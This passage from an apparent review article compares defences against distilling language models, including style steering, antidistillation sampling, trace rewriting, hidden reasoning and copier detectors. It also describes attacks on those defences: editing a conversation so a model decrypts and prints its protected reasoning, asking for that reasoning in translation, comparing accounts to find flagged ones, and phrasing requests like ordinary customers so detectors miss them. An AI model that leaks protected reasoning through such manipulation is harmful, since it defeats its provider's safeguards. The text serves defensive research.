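| Antidistillation sampling | 10.40% | 19.48% | 719 seconds |
| DOGe | 4.46% | 4.91% | 1,107 seconds |

Much of the extra time for style steering came from longer answers, which averaged 314 tokens instead of 247. With vLLM, software for running language models quickly, steering added no time per token. Antidistillation sampling can't run on vLLM, and took almost 25 hours to produce a training set that style steering produced in just over two, including the time to build the vectors. The table gives a fairer comparison because all the methods used the same, slower software.

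The comparison may also be unfair to antidistillation sampling because the teacher was a Gemma model and the proxy a Qwen model, which divide text into tokens differently. The method's bonuses depend on the teacher and the proxy sharing a vocabulary. Ngo and Chattopadhyay chose a Gemma proxy for DOGe for this reason, but don't explain how they matched the vocabularies for antidistillation sampling. If they matched tokens incorrectly, many bonuses went to the wrong tokens, which could explain why the teacher broke down at even a slightly higher setting.

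A language model also rated 50 answers from each defence for helpfulness and coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. Style steering scored 4.12 for helpfulness and 3.72 for coherence, while antidistillation sampling scored 3.46 and 3.40. DOGe scored highest on both, at 4.16 and 4.48, despite the loops in its answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay think the rating model gave too much weight to the fluent openings of DOGe's answers. If so, the same problem could affect the other ratings, though the worst text in a steered answer is at the start.

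### Copiers who clean the text

The researchers tested two ways for a copier to repair the traces. The first was DIPPER, an older program that replaces words and reorders sentences within a paragraph. Students trained on the paraphrased traces did no better than before, which is unsurprising because paraphrasing doesn't remove the digressions.

The second was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which rewrote each trace in plain language. Its instructions were to keep every calculation and remove anything irrelevant, and did not mention the four styles. This rewriting largely undid the defence. The distractor, dead-end and jargon traces, which had done the most damage on their own, became especially good training data. Ngo and Chattopadhyay attribute this to their length, since they contained more detail for the rewriter to keep than the shorter scratchpad traces did.

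The rewriter had 14 billion parameters and the teacher had 12 billion, so some of the improvement may have come from the rewriter's ability. A copier of a leading commercial model would not have a rewriter stronger than the teacher. But removing a digression from a finished solution is much easier than solving the problem, and the steering limit usually leaves a normal solution after the odd opening. A copier might get much of the same benefit from a simple program that deletes everything before the first numbered step, though the study did not test this.

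The same visible oddities weaken the argument that copiers will pay for bad data without noticing. Anyone who reads a few answers about babysitting that mention geology will suspect a problem. A copier who trains a small student before paying for the full set would also discover the problem at little cost.

### How much the detector has to catch

Ngo and Chattopadhyay simulated a detector that misses some requests by steering only some of the training answers for Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B. The students did about as well with up to half the answers steered as with none, and did markedly worse only at 75% and above. A detector that recognised half of a copier's requests would therefore give almost no protection.

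Recognising three quarters of a copier's requests may be difficult. Anthropic explained in February that a single distillation prompt can look harmless, and that the sign of copying is thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. A detector that relies on this pattern has to let the first requests receive unaltered answers. If a copier plans 100,000 requests, the service must start altering answers by the 25,000th to reach 75%. The networks that resell access to Claude also mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

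A copier with several accounts could also compare their answers to find out which accounts the service has flagged. If two accounts ask the same question and only one answer contains a digression, the copier can discard that account's answers and keep using the other. The 75% figure assumes a passive student that trains on everything, and it comes from training sets of a few thousand answers. In a collection of ten million, the remaining quarter would be 2.5 million clean answers, more than enough for a copier who could pick them out.

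Wrongly flagging honest accounts harms customers. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and the detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 999 honest accounts, about eleven for every copier it caught. Their owners would get longer answers with false starts, digressions or impenetrable vocabulary, and the provider would not tell them why, whereas a wrongly banned customer can at least complain. Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave measuring this harm to future work.

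### What providers withhold from everyone

Commercial providers protect their models' reasoning mainly by not releasing it. Anthropic says in its documentation that the reasoning customers see "is never the raw chain of thought". The service returns either a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field, and charges the same for both. In *Extended thinking*, its 2025 documentation for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave "preventing misuse" as a reason for the summaries. On Fable 5.1, even the short notes that the model writes between uses of outside tools are blank unless the customer changes a setting, according to Anthropic's Japanese-language guide *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*. OpenAI also shows summaries instead of raw reasoning, as Libon and colleagues note.

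Many providers have stopped returning token probabilities, and newer Claude models no longer let customers write the start of the reply. These measures need no detector, but they affect every customer. The software developer Andrew O'Shei objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that users pay for the hidden reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

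In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Libon and colleagues describe two defences in that code. One summarises what the model writes between tool uses. The other makes the server add false tool definitions to the model's instructions. A tool definition describes an outside function that the model can call, such as a file search, so a student trained on recorded sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. The false definitions were a switchable feature that Claude Code had to request, so a copier could have avoided them by removing the request. The leak shows that Anthropic had written this defence, but not how widely Anthropic used it or whether any student performed worse because of it.

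### Blocking attempts to recover the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning gave copiers a reason to look for ways to recover it. Claude's hidden reasoning travels back and forth with the conversation in encrypted form so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic explains on a support page that a user who edited the conversation before an encrypted block could get Claude to decrypt and print it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) similarly reports that the campaign's operators manipulated the models into reproducing their protected reasoning without breaking the company's encryption.

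Both companies have since restricted this route. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), which is in Chinese, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's measures. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit Claude's earlier context, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's service discards the later reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message. It also checks what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning.

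Anthropic also uses a classifier to block requests for the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. Like style steering, this defence is selective, but it openly blocks suspicious requests instead of answering them badly. 许 puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 wrongful blocks per million honest requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers can also be charged for blocked requests. Accounts that keep requesting the reasoning face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt.

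Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that copiers now harvest about 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI published its own results in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies' figures measure how much reasoning gets out, not how well students learn from what remains. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, and OpenAI's result applies only to the attacks it tried.

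### What students learn from summaries

If these measures work, a copier can get only answers and any summaries the provider offers. The table breaks down the results of the summary experiment in *The Distillation Game* by commercial model. It also shows the Llama-3.2-3B student's scores with full traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the freely available teacher in the other experiments.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
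|---|---|---|
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Full traces from the 7B teacher | about 57% | 15.17% |

Training on the commercial models' summaries improved the student's GSM8K score nearly as much as training on the smaller teacher's full traces, and Claude's summaries improved its MATH score slightly more than those traces did. A copier who wanted only these skills could have used the smaller teacher for free, so the experiment shows little about the harder abilities that make commercial models worth copying.

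Anthropic tested a harder skill, fixing faults in real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, according to 许. That 8.6-point gap is smaller than the drop style steering caused in some students on much easier problems. In tests on programming and defensive security, OpenAI also found that students learned more from exact traces than from summaries. 许's account doesn't include the Anthropic student's score before distillation, so it is unclear how much of the 71.8% came from Claude.

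## What the defences cost and what they have in common

Most figures for language-model defences come from the researchers who designed them, each using their own teacher, student and tests. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tests nine simple defences in the same experiment and does not propose one of its own.

### Nine simple defences on one teacher

The teacher was Qwen3-14B, answering without a separate reasoning trace, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student learned from responses to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. In three configurations, a second model paraphrased every response, with increasing freedom. In three more, the teacher deliberately gave plausible but wrong responses to 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts. The last three withheld information by deleting the working or by cutting responses off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

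Jiang uses one ratio for the copier and one for the customer. If $S$ is a test score, with a star for the defended condition, then

$$\mathrm{DE}=\frac{S^{*}_{\text{student}}}{S_{\text{student}}}\qquad \mathrm{DC}=1-\frac{S^{*}_{\text{teacher}}}{S_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Distillation effectiveness (DE) is the share of its score that the student keeps, and distillation cost (DC) is the share that users lose. A good defence makes both small. The tests were MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 programming problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversations, which a language model marks out of 10).

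| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher's DC, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 0 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0 |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 0.079 |
| 5% wrong responses | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 0.038 |
| 15% wrong responses | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 0.128 |
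| 30% wrong responses | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 0.235 |
| Working deleted | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 0.839 |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 0.130 |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 0.041 |

Only one of the 27 student scores fell substantially. Deleting the working more than halved the student's mathematics score, for a DE of 0.46, but did not lower its programming score. Jiang suggests that code contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the program itself. Wrong responses mainly affected conversation, and paraphrasing had no consistent effect. With 500 mathematics problems, sampling error alone is about 2 points per score, so most of the other differences in mathematics may be due to chance.

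The one success is hard to interpret because the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, and deleting the working from a finished response cannot make its answer wrong. Either the software deleted many of the answers along with the working, or the teacher answered again without working anything out. Either way, the student trained on responses whose answers were mostly missing or wrong, which may explain much of its own fall.

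The other results may understate what a defence can do. Jiang writes that 31.4% is far below the student's score before distillation but does not give that score. If distillation from the undefended teacher barely improved this already capable student, there was little improvement for a defence to prevent, and the ratios would be close to 1 whatever the defence did.

Jiang lists further limits. The teacher and student came from the same family, which may make copying easier, and the number of prompts was fixed. The model that scored the conversations was also the student's starting point. The copier was passive, so a better one could only reduce the protection. The comparison also left out defences that change how the teacher samples its tokens.

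### Three published defences on general questions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues filled part of that gap in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026). They applied antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger teacher than the defences' designers had used, and gave each copier 1,000 queries. Every student started from Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the students' average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic.

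| How the copier trained the student | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the teacher's answers | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| On answers to generated follow-up questions | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| To prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

The largest loss is 3.5 points, and two students improved slightly. These effects are much smaller than the losses of 20 to 50 points in some of the original experiments, but this was a weak test of the defences. Five of the six tests only compare the probabilities the student assigns to the options, so the student never has to write out its reasoning in them, and most of the queries were ordinary chat messages.

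The students may also have learned little to begin with. In a related experiment with Llama models, a student scored 60.7% after training on 100 answers, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Liu and colleagues do not report how accurate the defended teachers were, so their results cannot show how much accuracy the teachers lost because of the defence.

### The defences side by side

Each row below uses one representative set-up. This is CIFAR-100 for the three classifier defences and mostly school mathematics for the rest. Losses are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. "Passive" in the last column means the tests included no adaptive student. A dash marks a missing figure.

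| Defence | What changes | What the student sees | Teacher's loss | Passive student's loss and yardstick | Added run time | Strongest student tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher | Weights | Class probabilities | 0.02 | 6.7 below undistilled baseline | None | SCM: 3.8 above undistilled baseline |
| Stingy Teacher | Released probabilities | A few class probabilities | 0 | 25.6 below undistilled baseline | Negligible | Best of seven methods: 0.02 to 0.26 above label smoothing |
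| CMIM | Weights | Class probabilities | Gain of 0.09 | Up to 0.55 below label smoothing | None | Best of seven methods: 0.07 to 0.12 below label smoothing |
| DOGe | Final layer | Text | Gain of 1.5 | 12.9, yardstick unclear | None per token, but much longer answers in one test | Prompted to state its answer: 91% accuracy |
| Learned matrix | Logits | Logits for every token | 3.4 | 5.6 below undefended teacher's students | 9.6 million extra parameters to apply | Best of four methods: up to 3.3 above worked solutions alone |
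| Reinforcement-learning calibration | All weights | Probabilities for its own text | Gain of 1.0 | 24.8 below undistilled baseline | None per token | Passive |
| Antidistillation sampling | Token choice | Text | 5.1 | About 23 below undefended teacher's student | 193% | Reweighting: 5.2 below undefended teacher's student |
| Product of experts | Token choice | Text | 5.6 | About 18 below undefended teacher's student | 64% | Reweighting: 7.3 below undefended teacher's student |
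| PART | Finished trace | Reordered text | 0 | 10.2 below student of original traces | About 4% more computation | Passive |
| TARS | Finished trace | Text with sentences missing | 0 | Student falls to 11.9%, yardstick – | One extra pass over each trace | Four requests per question: 11.9% |
| Trace rewriting | Finished trace | Obscure or very short text | Gain of 2.8 | 49.1 below student of original traces | A full rewrite by a second model | Paraphrasing: worse than passive |
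| Answer-then-Edit | Finished trace | Vague outline | 0 | 47.2 below student of original traces | About 100% | Passive |
| Style steering | Activations | Text with odd openings | Hardly any | About 9% to 11%, unit unclear, below undefended teacher's students | 18% | Plain-language rewriting: mostly recovered |
| Deleting the working | Finished response | Final answers | 65.8 | 36.4 below undefended teacher's student | – | Passive |

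The rows can't be ranked against each other, because a loss of 49 points for one student and 7 for another may reflect different tests and starting points. Comparisons within a row are safer. When the student received a complete but distorted output, adapting to the defence usually recovered much of the loss. The few repairs tried against defences that remove material, such as TARS and trace rewriting, achieved almost nothing. CMIM is the only defence in the table that kept students below a baseline trained without a teacher across several distillation methods, and the margin was about a tenth of a point.

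### Why useful answers are training data

Jiang attributes the weakness of these defences to a "dual-use dilemma". Distillation copies the relation between prompts and good responses, which is also what customers pay for. If a defence leaves every final answer correct, a copier can discard the rest of the output and keep the questions with their correct answers. A sensible copier therefore loses at most the extra benefit of training on the full output instead of the answers alone.

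The benefit of training a student on full reasoning traces rather than answers alone varies greatly. In the GSM8K tests in *The Distillation Game*, nearly everything a student could learn by fine-tuning was in the reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, a student trained on answers alone came within about 4 points of one trained on full traces. A correct answer always carries some information, but fine-tuning can sometimes extract very little of it.

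A teacher's answers are more useful to a copier who continues with reinforcement learning, which needs answers to check against but no worked solutions. The teacher could supply answers to problems that have no published ones, though the experiments on distillation defences have used problems whose answers the copier already had.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* also tested how much a published summary helps someone copy a model. A weak model reconstructed approximate traces from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, small students that had started from these reconstructions did about as well as students that had started from the real hidden traces. The reconstructions gave the students a useful start without having to match the originals. The paper compares a mathematician who wants every step of a proof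 with a copier who wants the same steps as training data. If the model's owner leaves steps out, the answer is worse for both.

Jiang goes further and suggests that any rewording that keeps a response correct and preserves its meaning will also preserve its value for training. Jiang presents this as an observation from one experiment, not a proof. PART is evidence against the claim, because it keeps nearly all the information in a trace and still makes students worse.

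Copying may also have theoretical limits. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* derives lower bounds on the error of a student that learns from a finite number of randomly perturbed responses. Such a bound limits how closely the student can match its teacher, but even a rough copy can be useful.

How much a copier learns from a teacher's answers also depends on what the copier already has. In the tests, copiers with their own labels gained nothing extra from CMIM teachers, but a copier without labels would still benefit.

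### Defences tuned on a stand-in student

DOGe, the learned matrix, both sampling defences and calibration rely on a proxy student, and the search for a trace-rewriting instruction used three proxies. The owner has to assume that what harms the proxy will also harm a student with different weights and training data. The original experiments give some support for this assumption. Antidistillation sampling with a Qwen proxy harmed a Llama student, and replacing DOGe's proxy changed its results by less than a point.

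Other results are less encouraging. The learned matrix harmed students about half as much when they differed from the proxy. Liu and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling lowered one kind of copier's score by 3.5 points but did not lower another's, though both started from the same student model. The copier's training method can therefore matter as well as the choice of student.

A defence's effect can also depend on the task. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes a method for copying a model's ability to grade other models' answers. Its tests included a defence like DOGe, with a retrained final layer and a fixed proxy. With Qwen3-1.7B, the defence lowered accuracy by between 0.001 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was similar with a small Llama model. A grader's output is mostly a verdict, so a defence that keeps the verdicts correct can change little else. This is only one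 test, and a stronger setting might have lowered accuracy more.

Dao and colleagues use a proxy only while training their logit adapter, so the owner doesn't have to run a second model for every customer. The owner still has to guess what the copier's student will be like. Style steering uses no proxy, but it involves the same guesswork, because the most harmful style varied from student to student.

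### Weak students and strong ones

With classifiers, small students usually suffer most, though the plain CNN that a nasty teacher failed to harm on CIFAR-100 is an exception.

The evidence from language models is mixed on whether defences harm stronger students less, and it depends on whether the harm is measured in points lost or as a share of the score. Under PART, the largest student (32 billion parameters) kept 91% of its score, while the others kept 78% to 85%. Style steering also did the least damage to its strongest student. Trace rewriting took the most points from the stronger students on GSM8K, but mainly because they had more points to lose.

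This matters because the companies that model owners most want to stop can afford strong students. Researchers have tested few students above 8 billion parameters, and the two above that size in the PART experiments were passive.

### One output for every customer

Unless the owner can tell copiers from customers, both receive the damaged output, and it may affect customers more. In Jiang's experiment, giving wrong responses to 30% of prompts lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 23.5% and the student's by only 1.8%. A customer who asks once may get only a wrong answer, but a student trains on thousands of examples, and the correct ones reinforce each other while the mistakes mostly don't. The 512-token limit lowered the teacher's score by 13% and the student's by 5%. Paraphrasing lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%, because the rewriting broke some of the code, but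 lowered the student's by at most 1.4%.

Other defences avoid this, at least as measured by accuracy. CMIM improved its teachers slightly, and editing a finished trace doesn't change the answer. But a teacher can still give the right answer after its reasoning has become incoherent, which Dao and colleagues call "anti-distillation hacking".

A detector that caught enough of the copier's requests would let the owner spare honest customers. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors that examine queries in batches of 50. Two flagged every batch from a copier that generated its own follow-up questions. When the copier instead used a fixed pool of mostly ordinary user prompts, no detector flagged more than 5% of the batches. A copier can evidently avoid such detectors by asking the kinds of questions that customers ask. The false-alarm rates are very rough because they come from only four honest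 batches, so one false alarm adds 25 percentage points.

An owner can also make a model refuse questions on a whole subject. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* cites Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer certain cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a rival from using Fable 5 to improve its own model's skills in that area. This protects a narrow ability well, but honest security researchers lose access too. The trade is sensible for cybersecurity, according to the paper, but few owners would accept it for mathematics or programming in general.

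### Work on the copier's own machines

A provider can limit how many questions a customer asks and what the model returns but, as Libon and colleagues point out, has no control over what happens to the text afterwards. Repairs made after the text is returned undid much of the harm from nasty teachers, antidistillation sampling and style steering.

A copier's repairs can also make the student worse. Liu and colleagues had a copier rewrite watermarked answers before training on them. Translating the answers into French and back lowered the student's accuracy by 5 to 11 points, and paraphrasing them lowered it by up to 3.6. Paraphrasing rewritten reasoning traces also made students worse. A copier who doesn't know which defence the provider uses may damage good data, although a test on a small sample would usually reveal this.

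Cleaning can remove a digression or a repeated word, but it cannot restore a calculation that the owner deleted. Owners who want protection that survives cleaning therefore have more reason to withhold content, even though this harms users most.

### Where classifiers and language models differ

Classifier experiments usually give the copier the teacher's own training pictures and labels. The copier could do nearly as well without the teacher, so an ordinary teacher adds only a few points, and a defence succeeds if it removes them. A language-model copier often has questions but no worked solutions, and a teacher can then add 50 points. A defence that removes half of that gain still leaves the copier 25 points better off for querying the teacher. Labels also help a classifier's copier recognise false peaks, but many language-model tasks have no answer key.

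The owner of a classifier has more freedom to alter its output than the owner of a text model, because many customers will never look at the probabilities below the top class, whereas text has no part that customers can be expected to ignore. CMIM's ideal of a single output for each class also has no obvious counterpart in text, because a question may have many good answers and the customer wants one that fits the details of the request.

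A CIFAR-100 classifier has one task, so a single accuracy figure measures most of what can be copied from it. The same defence can affect a language model's many skills very differently, as in Jiang's experiment. A copier who wants one skill can look for weaknesses in how the defence protects it, while the owner has to protect every skill worth copying and keep them all useful to customers.
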